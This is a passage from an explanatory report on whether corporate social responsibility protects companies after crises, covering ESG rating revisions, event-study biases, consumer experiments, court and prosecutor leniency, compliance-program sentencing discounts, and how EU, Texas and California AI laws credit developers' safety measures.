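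The retroactive changes to the ratings favored companies whose shares had done well. In the original data, environmental and social scores didn't predict returns. In the new data, companies that scored one standard deviation higher had returns 0.94 percentage points higher the following year. A researcher with the new data would conclude that responsible companies had been better investments, but no investor could have used those scores at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect a commercial motive, because investors pay for ratings that predict returns. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of changes and had no direct evidence of intent.

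Refinitiv kept changing old scores after that. Between February 9 and March 23, 2021, 86% of them changed, mostly by small amounts, although the underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies.

A score rewritten after a crisis could partly reflect how well the company came through it, when it should describe the company beforehand. But rewriting probably doesn't explain why Albuquerque and colleagues disagree with Demers and colleagues about the COVID-19 crash, because neither result depended on Refinitiv's scores.

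### Ratings that already count past scandals

Because KLD counts recent fines and controversies as concerns, the poorly rated companies in an event study include some with earlier scandals. These companies may lose more market value after a new crisis because investors expect courts to treat repeat offenders harshly, even if good works earn other companies no credit. KLD isn't unusual in counting past incidents, since three of the six providers in *Aggregate Confusion* had indicators for environmental fines and three had indicators for toxic spills.

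Researchers often use the previous year's rating so that the scandal can't affect it, but this can fail because many scandals develop slowly. Suppose regulators start investigating a carmaker's brakes in October, KLD records a concern in December, and the company announces a recall in March. Researchers would then treat the concern as an earlier bad record that made the recall more damaging, although both came from the same faulty brakes. They could check for this by removing fines and controversies from the rating and seeing whether a good rating still appears to reduce the damage.

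### How better management can create a false cushion

Suppose every carmaker is worth $20 billion and repairing a faulty car costs $1,000. Investors ignore reputation and simply subtract the cost of repairs from a company's value. Well-run carmakers notice a fault after selling 100,000 cars, so a recall costs them $100 million, or 0.5% of their value. Badly run ones notice after 300,000 cars and lose 1.5%.

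Suppose 70% of highly rated carmakers are well run, compared with 30% of low-rated ones, and that after a recall the highly rated carmakers lose 0.8% of their value on average while the low-rated ones lose 1.2%. A high rating appears to save a company 0.4% of its value, or $80 million, even though the difference comes from the size of the recalls and not from forgiveness. Adjusting for company size wouldn't help, because all the carmakers are the same size. The researcher would have to compare recalls of the same number of cars.

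Minor found fewer recalls at companies with high product ratings, which suggests that they were better run and may have had smaller recalls too. About a tenth of the recall announcements in that study estimated direct costs, such as replacing faulty tires. Where share prices fell, these costs averaged 38% of the loss in market value. The rest could include expected lawsuits as well as damage to reputation. Minor takes these figures as a sign that direct costs didn't drive the results, but they don't show whether highly rated companies had lower direct costs. If those companies did, their shares would have fallen less even if their reputations gave them no protection.

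### Which events researchers count

Researchers who choose their own events may, even unintentionally, favor those that fit their theory. Minor describes the 178 events that Godfrey and colleagues studied as "opportunistically drawn". He avoided the problem by using recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had indexed, but this leaves the choice to the newspaper, which favors large recalls. Minor argues that any effect of reputation should appear in large recalls.

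The newspaper's choice of which recalls to report could still bias the comparison. If it reports every large recall but reports small ones only at companies already known for trouble, the recalls of companies with bad reputations would be milder on average, which would hide a cushion. If editors instead like to expose virtuous companies and so report their small recalls too, the bias would create a false cushion. A complete official list of recalls would avoid both problems.

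### Disagreement and the cushion in China

Pan and Jia (2026), in *Does ESG Rating Divergence Undermine the Insurance-like Effect of ESG?*, tested whether disagreement between raters weakens the protection associated with good ratings. They studied 1,552 corrections that Chinese companies made to their published accounts between 2013 and 2023, and averaged each company's rankings from three to five raters. Companies with an average one standard deviation higher lost 0.25 percentage points less of their market value over three days, a difference of $50 million for a company worth $20 billion.

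The cushion was smaller when raters disagreed more. According to the estimates, it disappears when a company's rankings have a standard deviation of about 30 percentile points, for example when three raters place it at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. The average standard deviation was 24 points. Disagreement that lasted several years seemed to weaken the cushion more, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

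Pan and Jia argue that disagreement among raters makes investors doubt a company's good record. But disagreement would shrink the estimated protective effect even if investors never looked at ratings, because an average of conflicting ratings is a worse measure of what the company did.

The cushion is also uncertain because it appeared only after adjustment for factors such as profitability. In the raw data, ratings and abnormal returns were uncorrelated. The adjustment may be right, since more profitable companies had better ratings but larger losses.

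Pan and Jia also repeated the analysis with false dates, when there should have been no cushion. The estimate was close to zero with dates 90 days before the real announcements, but nearly three-quarters as large as the real estimate with dates 45 days before. The 45-day estimate wasn't statistically distinguishable from either zero or the real estimate.

The strongest finding is that good responsibility ratings were associated with smaller losses after 1,306 corrections of honest errors, but with larger losses after 226 corrections that involved fraud or other violations. The difference between the two effects was about three times its standard error. This fits the idea that people give a good company the benefit of the doubt after an honest error but not after a fraud.

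### Small samples and publication bias

Only 7% of the company-years in Minor's data had a high product rating. If the same was true of the recalls, the estimated saving of $1 billion is based on about 17 of them. The standard error was between 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, so only an estimate of about 2 points or more could be statistically significant. If the true cushion were 1 point, any significant estimate from such a study would be at least double the true value.

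If journals prefer statistically significant results, small studies will tend to be published only when their estimates are large. The published evidence will then exaggerate how much social responsibility protects companies after a crisis, even if every researcher is honest. Across four of the event studies, the estimates get smaller as the number of events grows, which is consistent with this publication bias.

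| Study | Events | Comparison | Estimated cushion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 192–242 | High or low product rating | 2.5–3.2 over two days |
| Shiu and Yang | 1,384 | Twice the industry's average score for three years, or the average | 0.8 over seven days |
| Pan and Jia | 1,552 | One standard deviation in average ranking | 0.25 over three days |
| Yun | 118,234 | Top two-thirds or bottom third of scores | 0.08 over three days |

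Publication bias would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the events studied and the comparisons made. A recall reported in the *Wall Street Journal* threatens a company's reputation more than most of the incidents in Yun's database. To correct for publication bias, a reviewer would have to put the estimates in common units, look for unpublished studies, and check whether less precise studies find larger cushions for equally serious events. Some studies that found no cushion were published, including those by Bae and colleagues and Demers and colleagues, so any bias isn't absolute.

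Testing many subgroups causes a similar problem within a single study. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Pan and Jia ran seven further tests of what changes the cushion. Four were significant only at the looser 10% level, so those four are much weaker evidence than the result on fraud.

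### What a convincing study needs

A convincing study would need a change in CSR unrelated to expected scandals. Comparing companies that chose their own level of CSR is not enough, because companies that expect trouble or are better run may choose more of it.

Changes in rating methods offer a partial solution. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) studies how companies responded when Refinitiv revised its method and their scores suddenly changed. Researchers could also test whether companies that lost points in the revision suffered more in their next scandal. Because the companies' conduct hadn't changed, this would measure the effect of the rating but not of the conduct behind it. The revision also wasn't random, since it penalized secretive companies by giving them zero instead of 0.5 for items they didn't report. Changes in the rules on short selling (betting that a share price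 will fall) provide another outside shock.

Pan and Jia, like Kim and colleagues, used the ratings of nearby companies to predict each company's own. This gave an estimate five times as large as the original, with a wide margin of error. The method assumes that location affects investors' reactions only through the company's CSR. That assumption could fail if, for example, a region with strict regulators had both better ratings and milder scandals.

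The study would also have to compare equally severe events. For example, several carmakers might recall cars because they all bought the same faulty airbag. Researchers could then compare carmakers with different responsibility records while adjusting for the numbers of recalled cars and injuries.

Finally, researchers would have to follow the companies for years to tell forgiveness from a delayed penalty. Share prices are poorly suited to this because they vary too much over long periods. Muktadir-Al-Mukit's three-day returns have a standard deviation of 4.56 percentage points. If each day's movement is independent, that would grow to about 42 points over a year of 250 trading days, and a cushion of 1 or 2 points would be very hard to detect. Sales, legal settlements and staff departures would be more useful. Yun's study comes closest to this design because it compared companies named in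 the same incident and followed their earnings until the end of the next year, but those companies had still chosen their own CSR.

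## Experiments with consumers and investors

Experiments generally find that people judge a company less harshly after a crisis if they have first read that it was socially responsible. The benefit shrinks or disappears when the failure contradicts the company's record, and it depends on who is judging. Many of the experiments can't show whether the good record softened the effect of the crisis or only made people like the company more to begin with.

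### What an experiment adds

In the market studies, companies chose their own level of CSR and went through different crises. An experimenter can instead describe the same crisis to every participant and randomly choose who first reads about the company's good CSR record. If the two groups' judgments of the company then differ by more than chance would produce, the record caused the difference.

Kim (2013), in *Corporate Ability or Virtue?*, used this method with 394 American students and an invented food company. About half the students read ratings, either all good or all bad, of how the company treated the environment, its employees and the community. The rest read similar ratings of its competence, such as the quality of its products. Everyone then read a news article about people who had fallen ill from the company's instant soup. In one version, an unknown outsider had put cyanide in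 the soup, and in the other, dirty conditions at the company had contaminated it with *E. coli*.

### Whom people blame

Attribution is psychologists' term for how people explain why something happened. In the theory Kim tested, people blame a company more for a crisis if the cause came from inside the company, is likely to last, and was within the company's control. They would therefore blame a soup company more for contamination from a filthy factory, which meets all three conditions, than for a single poisoning by a stranger, which meets none. A good record could earn a company the benefit of the doubt by persuading people that the cause was outside the company or unlikely to recur.

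Kim found some evidence of this. On seven-point scales, students who had read about a good social record thought the cause was less internal (4.5 against 4.9) and less lasting (3.7 against 4.4). They also thought it was slightly less controllable, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, they blamed the company less (4.5 against 5.1).

| Cause of the illness | Blame, good record | Blame, bad record | Opinion of company, good record | Opinion of company, bad record |
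|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by an outsider | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Dirty conditions at the company | 5.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The record hardly affected how much students blamed the company for the poisoning, presumably because few would have blamed it anyway. It made a large difference, about one standard deviation, when the company was at fault. This result fits poorly with Minor and Morgan's theory, since the article left little doubt about the cause. Kim also found that students who had read about a good record thought better of the company however much they blamed it, which is closer to Godfrey's idea of goodwill.

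To test whether responsibility insures a company's reputation, researchers have to compare how far opinions fall in a crisis, not just where they end up. Suppose people rate a responsible company 5 out of 7 and an ordinary one 4, and a crisis lowers both ratings by 1.5 points. The responsible company is still rated a point higher, but its good works gave it the same advantage before the crisis and did nothing to reduce the damage.

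Kim measured opinions of the company before and after the crisis but reported the falls only for companies with good records, comparing those known for responsibility with those known for competence. Opinions of the products fell further for the company known for competence, while opinions of the company itself fell about equally. The experiment also had no company with an unremarkable record, so some of the gap in blame may be a penalty for a bad record rather than a reward for a good one, a problem the market studies share.

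Klein and Dawar (2004) ran one of the best-known experiments on harmful products. According to Kim, they found that people's beliefs about a company's CSR influenced how much they blamed it and how they rated the brand. In *Consumer Perceptions of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Smith, Read and López-Rodríguez (2010) point out that this result applied only to consumers who were sensitive to CSR, so a company can't expect CSR to protect its reputation much among customers who don't care about it.

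### The halo effect

The halo effect that distorts professional ratings also affects consumers, who use a few facts about a company to guess the rest. This matters for the dispute between the two theories. If people infer from a free nursery for employees that a company also looks after its customers, almost any good work could earn it the benefit of the doubt, even charity, which Minor and Morgan treat as weak evidence of care.

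Such guesses can be correct. If companies that recycle also treat their workers better, recycling is good evidence of how a company treats its workers. Smith and colleagues call this a true halo, and use the term illusory halo when people see a link that doesn't exist or overestimate its strength.

An experiment with 165 students in France tested for a halo effect. The students read about a fictional printer maker. Some read about one good initiative, such as recycling ink cartridges, and others read about none. Those who read about an initiative expected the company to behave better in the same area. Only one initiative, free child care at the factories, also raised expectations in other areas.

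Smith and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 520 students and 12 initiatives that were more ambitious. One was a fast-food chain that served salad and fruit instead of fries unless customers asked otherwise. Students who read about it also rated the company higher for how it treated the community and the environment. For each initiative, the researchers compared ratings in three unrelated areas with those from a group that read about no initiative. Students who had read about an initiative gave higher ratings in 34 of the 36 comparisons.

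That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 36 comparisons used the same control group, so if those students happened to be unusually critical, nearly every initiative would appear to have a halo. Eight of the comparisons remained significant in a test designed for comparisons that share a control group, which is still good evidence that the halo exists, though neither experiment involved a crisis.

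Smith and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the halo to look more responsible than they are. A company could choose one cheap, attractive initiative and let people assume it also behaved well in other areas. In the experiments, the halo did not depend on the company actually being good in those areas.

### Responsibility and competence

The halo can extend to products. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Chernev and Blair, 2015) reports that people think better of a company's products when the company does good. But in an experiment by Luchs and colleagues (2007), cited by Smith and colleagues, people assumed that ethical products worked less well. Someone who thinks that doing good uses up a company's money and attention might see a defective product as the natural result.

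*Does being socially responsible buffer reputation loss in a product crisis?* (Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 137 people at a university in Beijing. The researchers first asked participants for their views on social responsibility, such as whether it drains a company's resources. Participants then saw a web page for an invented kitchenware company, which stressed either its social responsibility or its research and development. Finally, they read that dozens of customers had complained about the company's new microwave ovens, which were very noisy and had a faulty power supply.

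On average, people rated the two versions of the company about equally. But people who saw responsibility and competence as compatible (one standard deviation above the average) rated the responsible company 0.53 points higher on a seven-point scale. People who saw them as conflicting (one standard deviation below) rated it 0.24 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Blame followed the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant in either group, though it came close in one.

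The experiment compared the responsible company with one known for research, so it doesn't show how either would do against a company known for nothing in particular. The web pages may also have differed in appeal. In a trial with 30 people, the page about responsibility scored 0.71 points higher, more than the effect in the main experiment. Li and colleagues treated the pages as equal because the gap wasn't statistically significant, but a trial that small could easily miss a real difference. However, a more attractive page would not explain why only some participants favored the responsible company.

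### When the failure concerns responsibility itself

In *Corporate Social Responsibility as Insurance*, Hickman and Wong-On-Wing compared how investors reacted to a company that publicized its focus on CSR and to a traditional company. They expected the focus on CSR to protect the company after an ordinary business failure, but to stop helping or even backfire after a social or environmental one.

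Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between losing protection and backfiring. Suppose a traditional company loses 2 points of investors' approval after either an ordinary failure or a pollution scandal, while a CSR-focused company loses only 1 point after the ordinary failure. If the CSR-focused company loses 2 points after the pollution scandal, its record no longer protects it, and if it loses 3, its record has made the damage worse.

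Hickman and Wong-On-Wing found clear support only for the loss of protection. The backfire went in the predicted direction but wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't settle whether it occurs. They also found that the protection after ordinary failures worked through investors' opinion of the company's reputation.

These results conflict with Yun's finding that good environmental and social ratings reduced losses after environmental and social incidents. The results may differ because Yun used ratings, which are meant to reflect conduct, whereas the company in the experiment had drawn attention to its own virtue. It may also have been unclear who was at fault in many of Yun's incidents, and Effron and Monin found that related good deeds help in such cases.

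Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) studied the conflict between claims and conduct more directly by giving consumers inconsistent information about a company's CSR. According to Smith and colleagues, the inconsistency affected consumers' reactions because it made the company seem hypocritical. Researchers have offered the same explanation for the larger market losses of companies that talk about virtue.

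Exaggeration may be no safer than lying. In *Different Shades of Greenwashing*, an experiment about cruise companies, lies and half-lies about green behavior both left a company with a worse reputation than truly green behavior did, by about the same amount. This doesn't show whether exaggerating is worse for a company than saying nothing. Even companies that behaved well lost some of their reputation if they took credit they didn't deserve.

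### Higher expectations after a denial

A good record can also limit what a company can say during a crisis. In *Brands in Crises*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, Uzunogullari (2024) asked 802 adults to read about an invented grocery chain ranked either high or low in a study of social responsibility. In the story, a fire then destroyed a supplier's factory and trapped workers inside. The chain always expressed sympathy, but it promised to investigate in some versions and denied responsibility in others.

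| Chain's record | Opinion if it promised to investigate | Opinion if it denied responsibility | Cost of the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.02 | 3.90 | 1.12 |
| Low | 2.92 | 2.23 | 0.69 |

Denial lowered the responsible chain's score by 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Before participants read about the fire, Uzunogullari also asked how warmly they felt toward the chain and how ethically they expected it to behave. Denial did more damage among people with high expectations, while warm feelings made no detectable difference. Uzunogullari concludes that good deeds raise expectations more than they give a company license to misbehave.

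Even after denying responsibility, the responsible chain scored almost a point higher than the irresponsible chain that had promised to investigate. Denial lowered the responsible chain's score by more points, but this may also be because scores could not go below 1. The responsible chain lost 28% of the 4.02 points it could lose, a smaller share than the irresponsible chain, which lost 36% of its 1.92 points.

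Every participant read about the fire, so the experiment shows how a company's record changes the effect of a denial after a crisis, but not how it changes the effect of the crisis itself. In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, the 400 adult participants often accepted that the chain might not be legally liable but still thought it had a moral duty to the supplier's workers. A company with a good record has more approval to lose if it answers such people with a legal defense.

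### How much consumers reward good works in general

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, show how people respond to a company's good works in ordinary times. They don't measure whether those works protect the company in a crisis, but they help separate that insurance effect from everyday liking.

*Can Consumers' Altruistic Inferences Solve the CSR Initiative Puzzle?* (Carrillat, Plewa and colleagues, 2024) combined 162 studies, almost all of them experiments that compared people who learned of a CSR initiative with people who learned of none or a weaker one. On average, the initiative improved responses by 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical person who heard about the initiative was more favorable than about 61% of the comparison group. A gap of that size after a crisis could therefore reflect this general effect of CSR rather than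 insurance.

The effect varies widely around the average. Carrillat and colleagues estimate that in a new but similar setting it could lie between −0.34 and 0.92. In industries that many people consider harmful, such as tobacco, the predicted effect was −0.41, meaning that good works made people think worse of the company. The effect has also shrunk over time, which matches Flammer's finding that share prices rose less on good environmental news in later decades.

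Coelho do Vale, Verga Matos and de Almeida (2025), in *Meta-Analysis on the impact of Corporate Social Responsibility Initiatives on Consumer Attitudes*, found an average effect nearly three times as large, a correlation of 0.38, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations. But their 744 results included simple correlations, for example between how responsible people think a company is and how much they like it. The halo effect alone can produce such a correlation, because people who like a company tend to assume it is responsible. The estimate from experiments is therefore the better guide to the effect of good works.

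Consumers may also favor donations over improvements to a company's own operations. Carrillat and colleagues predict an effect of 0.36 for philanthropy and 0.40 for campaigns that donate part of each sale, but only 0.21 for operational improvements, such as better treatment of employees. They found that people respond better when a company seems altruistic, and a company benefits more obviously from improving its operations than from giving money away. If forgiveness follows the same pattern, a company would be forgiven more readily if it had donated money than if it had made its factory safer.

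Peng, Eisend and colleagues (2025) combined 940 results from 43 countries in *A meta-analysis of corporate social responsibility effects* and found that core CSR activities generally drew a better response than extended ones. They based these categories on theories about a company's stakeholders. If core activities are those that serve the groups closest to the business, such as customers and employees, then consumers do reward some of the work that prevents harm. The two analyses sort activities differently, so their different findings don't directly contradict each other.

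### From the experiment to real life

Most of the crisis experiments use invented companies. This keeps existing opinions out of the results but also leaves out years of habit and loyalty. Carrillat and colleagues found no detectable difference between real and invented companies, or between students and other people, in how much good works improved responses. This is somewhat reassuring, although a crisis might reveal differences that don't appear in ordinary times.

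Relying on stated intentions is a larger problem. Telling a researcher that you would stop buying a brand takes no effort, while a driver who avoids one company's gas may have to go farther or pay more. Sales records, such as those from BP's stations after its 2010 oil spill, are a better test of what customers do. Participants in an experiment also answer within minutes of reading about the crisis, so their answers don't show whether anger or forgiveness lasts.

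The records in the experiments are also unusually clear. The company in Kim's experiment got either all good or all bad ratings, and students scored its responsibility at 5.8 out of 7 with the good ratings and 2.1 with the bad ones. Few real companies differ so plainly, and professional raters often disagree about which are better, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much a typical good record would help.

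In experiments, researchers make sure that participants know the company's record of social responsibility. Uzunogullari removed 12 people from one experiment because they failed an attention check. Outside experiments, as Coelho do Vale and colleagues note, consumers may know little about companies' good works, and a record they haven't noticed can't affect whom they blame.

A company can try to solve this by mentioning its good works during the crisis, but that gives people a reason to distrust it. Vanhamme and Grobben (2009) found that such claims worked better for companies with a long history of CSR than for those with a short one, because people were less skeptical. This agrees with Shiu and Yang's finding that only a long record was associated with smaller losses in share price. But history may not be enough if the motive looks selfish. In one experiment in *The Role of CSR in Crises*,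 the effect of a company's CSR history on people's willingness to buy depended on why they thought it had done the good works.

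## Leniency from regulators, prosecutors and courts

Prosecutors and jurors can informally go easier on a company they think well of, although the law gives no credit for a good reputation. Leniency can also be formal, when the law itself lowers the penalty because the company took precautions beforehand. The best evidence of informal leniency comes from a study of bribery fines. Formal leniency can reduce a penalty far more, but American courts have hardly ever granted the discount for an effective compliance program.

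### Fines for foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it illegal for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The working paper *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) covers 131 cases under the act against listed American companies between 1989 and 2016. The average penalty was $22 million. Nearly all ended in a negotiated settlement, which leaves prosecutors a lot of discretion.

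In their model, each side compares a settlement with what it expects if talks fail. Suppose the sentencing guidelines suggest a fine of $20 million. Without a deal, the government expects to collect $12 million after legal costs, and the company expects to pay $16 million including its own legal costs. They settle halfway, at $14 million. If a jury would be kinder to a well-liked company, those figures might fall to $8 million and $12 million, and the settlement to $10 million. A good reputation can therefore lower a fine even if the prosecutor doesn't care about it and no jury hears the case. Prosecutors may also give the company the benefit of the doubt.

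Hong and colleagues compared each company's KLD score with those of others in its industry. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a penalty about 30% lower, a reduction of $6.6 million from the average. They treated a difference in logarithms as a percentage, which overstates the reduction. The correct conversion, 1 − e^(−0.30), gives 26%, or $5.7 million.

Well-rated companies might pay less because their bribes were less serious. Hong and colleagues allowed for the revenue each company earned from its bribes, which they had to estimate in 48 cases. They also predicted each company's rating from the length of its home state's legal code, adjusted for population. More state law should push companies toward better behavior at home, but it shouldn't affect what a subsidiary's staff do in China or Iraq. This method gave a reduction of 65%, or 48% after the same correction.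 The figure drops to 36% in a version that doesn't assume fines rise in exact proportion to bribe revenue.

They found no sign that companies from states with more law paid smaller bribes or paid them for fewer years. Well-rated companies were also no more likely to report themselves, and prosecutors seemed to give their cases about as much attention as others. So neither severity nor self-reporting clearly explains the lower fines. Cooperation later in the investigation might, but the study didn't measure it. Prosecutors officially reward cooperation, so part of the apparent leniency could be credit for cooperating.

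The size of the discount is very uncertain. All companies in a state get the same value for the length of its laws, so the 131 cases amount to a comparison of at most 44 states. States with longer laws also have higher wages and better-paid judges, though adjusting for these differences didn't shrink the estimate. For settlements before 2009, the simpler comparison used ratings from the year of the settlement, when KLD could already have counted the bribery as a concern, so a worse scandal could have both lowered the rating and increased the fine. The method based on state law is less exposed to this problem because a company's bribery doesn't affect the length of its state's laws.

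### Lawsuits and juries

A good CSR record may also make a company less likely to be sued. Barnett, Hartmann and Salomon (2018) followed 408 American companies from 2002 to 2011 and found that those with more CSR faced fewer lawsuits, according to NYU Stern Center for Sustainable Business' *Professor Robert Salomon Receives Bright Idea Award for Study on CSR*. People may have been reluctant to sue companies they liked, or these companies may have given them less reason to. Companies with more CSR were also more likely to set money aside for litigation, which the researchers think may reflect greater openness.

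If CSR works as insurance against lawsuits, it should be worth most to companies likely to be sued. Koh, Qian and Wang (2014) tested this in *Firm Litigation Risk and the Insurance Value of Corporate Social Performance*, using 15,504 company-years between 1991 and 2007. A CSR score one standard deviation higher was associated with a share value 6.8% higher in industries where shareholders often sue, such as biotechnology and computers, and 4.0% higher in other industries.

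The extra 2.8 points seem too large to come from insurance alone. For a company worth $2 billion, that is about $57 million, while Koh and colleagues cite an average class-action settlement of $22.6 million between 1996 and 2005. Even allowing for legal fees and distracted executives, a company would have to expect several lawsuits to justify paying that much for milder treatment. Computer and biotechnology companies may gain more from CSR for other reasons, such as competition for skilled staff. The study also measured how investors valued companies and did not measure how courts treated them.

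Fear of lawsuits also affects what companies say about their good works. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Morrison* decision made it harder for investors who bought shares abroad to sue in American courts. Foreign companies that also list their shares in the United States then used more optimistic language in their ESG reports, according to a study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting?* (2024). But ESG Dive reports that a lower risk of lawsuits also gives companies less need for ESG reports as "insurance". The threat of a lawsuit may therefore encourage companies to publish reports while discouraging them from exaggerating.

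Juries seem less likely to find admired companies liable, but they seem to punish them more heavily when they do. McDonnell and King (2018), in *Order in the Court*, studied more than 500 employment discrimination suits that reached a jury between 1997 and 2008. They compared companies one standard deviation above and below the average in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies. Juries were about 10% less likely to find the more admired companies liable. When juries did find a company liable, the predicted punitive damages, which punish a company rather than compensate the victim, were $3.1 million for a more admired company and $1.3 million for a less admired one.

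An admired company's harsher punishment when found liable can easily outweigh its better odds of winning. Suppose juries find the less admired company liable in 60% of trials and the admired one in 50%. Average punitive damages per trial would be $0.8 million for the less admired company and $1.5 million for the admired one. The admired company would still avoid some compensatory damages by winning more often.

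McDonnell and King also used *Fortune*'s list of the best companies to work for, which is closer to a measure of CSR than general admiration is. A good place on that list did not detectably protect companies from being found liable, but it raised predicted punitive damages from $1.3 million to $3.6 million. They suggest that jurors may not know about a company's reputation as an employer until the plaintiff's lawyers use it to argue for a harsher punishment.

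Under formal law, however, a company can be known as a good employer and still not qualify for protection from punitive damages. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Eases Standard For Recovery Of Punitive Damages Under Title VII* explains that an employer can avoid these damages for discrimination by its managers if it made good-faith efforts to obey the law. Good pay and benefits don't count as such efforts, but a complaints procedure that staff actually use might.

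### The discount for a compliance program

A compliance program is the rules, training and checks a company uses to try to prevent and detect crimes by its own people. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) sets out how such a program affects a fine. The court starts with a base fine, usually the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and an amount from a table. It then calculates a culpability score, which determines the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine.

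The U.S. Sentencing Commission starts every company at 5 points. A company gains points if, for example, its senior managers took part in the crime or the company obstructed the investigation. It loses 3 points if it had an effective compliance program when the crime happened. It loses 2 points if it cooperates and accepts responsibility, or 5 if it also reported the crime before the government started investigating.

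Suppose a company gained $10 million from a fraud in which no senior manager took part, and that this is the base fine.

| | Culpability score | Multipliers | Range of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program, no cooperation | 5 | 1.0–2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Effective program only | 2 | 0.4–0.8 | $4–8 million |
| Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility only | 3 | 0.6–1.2 | $6–12 million |
| Effective program, cooperation and acceptance | 0 | 0.05–0.2 | $0.5–2 million |

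The program cuts the fine by 60% if the company doesn't cooperate and by more than 80% if it does. Both cuts are larger than the 26% to 48% that Hong and colleagues' results, corrected for the logarithmic scale, imply for a better CSR rating. The company can't keep the proceeds, because the court adds to the fine any gain the company hasn't given up in other ways. The U.S. Sentencing Commission also withholds the 3 points from a company that learned of the crime and unreasonably delayed reporting it.

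A company gets no credit for charity under this formula. The law rewards care related to the offense, as Minor and Morgan argue outsiders should. It also gives more credit for reporting a crime than for having tried to prevent it, whereas the insurance Godfrey describes depends on what a company did before the crisis. But a company can report only the crimes it finds, so the credit for reporting gives it another reason to pay for effective checks.

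### Whether the program has to work

Federal courts have almost never given organizations the sentencing discount for an effective compliance program. Of the 4,946 organizations they sentenced between 1992 and 2021, only 11 received it, and 89.6% had no program at all (Grilli, Maass and Ray, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, 2022).

Good programs may still be rewarded. About 70% of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small businesses seldom have formal programs. Large companies more often avoid conviction. Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* notes that they receive most of the agreements in which prosecutors drop or postpone charges in return for promises to reform. If a good program helps a company get such an agreement, the benefit never appears in the sentencing figures. Because these figures cover only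 organizations that were sentenced, they also can't test Grilli and colleagues' suggestion that having no program may make prosecution more likely.

The fine formula also covers only some crimes. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, judges follow different instructions for environmental crimes, which were among the most common offenses in fiscal year 2025. The Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* reports that judges applied the formula in 36 of that year's 110 cases, and that none of those 36 organizations earned the credit for reporting its own crime.

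Prosecutors make most decisions about large companies. The Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, tells them to ask whether a compliance program is well designed, whether the company gives it enough money and authority, and whether it works in practice. A prosecutor might ask whether compliance staff can see the payment records, whether anyone has tested the controls, and whether the company disciplined a manager who ignored them. A crime doesn't by itself prove that the program failed, since no program catches everything.

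Outsiders can rarely see how prosecutors answer these questions, because the negotiations are private. Later supervision relies heavily on the companies. ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review* says that the Justice Department's fraud section was overseeing programs at 39 companies. Of these, 33 reported on their own progress and only six had an independent monitor. Prosecutors can challenge a company's report, but the company chooses the evidence they see first.

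Public Citizen found that 15% of the agreements with large corporations involved repeat offenders. Some of these companies had presumably promised better compliance the first time. But in a company with 100,000 employees, some will commit crimes even if the compliance program is good, so the figure is only weak evidence that prosecutors accept programs that exist mainly on paper.

Prosecutors can also decline to bring a case. Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* describes a Justice Department policy of doing so when a company reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless the offense was especially serious. The department reported five such decisions in 2025. All three conditions concern what the company does after the misconduct, so its earlier social responsibility work doesn't qualify it.

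### Credit for AI safety measures

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes precautions relevant to fines but doesn't set a fixed discount for them. Article 99, which covers most companies that build or use AI systems, requires national authorities to consider the technical and organizational measures a company had taken, whether it was negligent, whether it reported the violation itself, and what it did to limit the harm. They must also consider how many people the violation affected and how badly. A company could therefore receive a lower fine both for having taken precautions and for having caused less damage.

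Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In setting the amount, the Commission must take into account commitments the developer made under a code of practice, but the article doesn't mention whether those commitments prevented any harm. Their effect on the fine will depend largely on whether the Commission asks for evidence that the developer kept them. A developer that signed the code and then ignored it might be fined more than one that never signed.

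A Texas law passed in 2025 comes closer to rewarding substantive work. It bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, but protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. It also protects a company that both finds the violation through internal review and substantially follows a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

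An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have protected AI developers more broadly. If an approved private body had certified a developer's model, the developer could have used the certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The value of that protection would have depended on how strict the certifier was, and developers would have had reason to look for a lenient one. The defense could also have created moral hazard, since a certified developer would bear less of the cost of an accident.

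California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they don't follow it, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes empty promises riskier, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, because skipping a demanding test breaks the law if they committed to it but may not if they never mentioned it.

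## Johnson & Johnson, BP and Volkswagen after their crises

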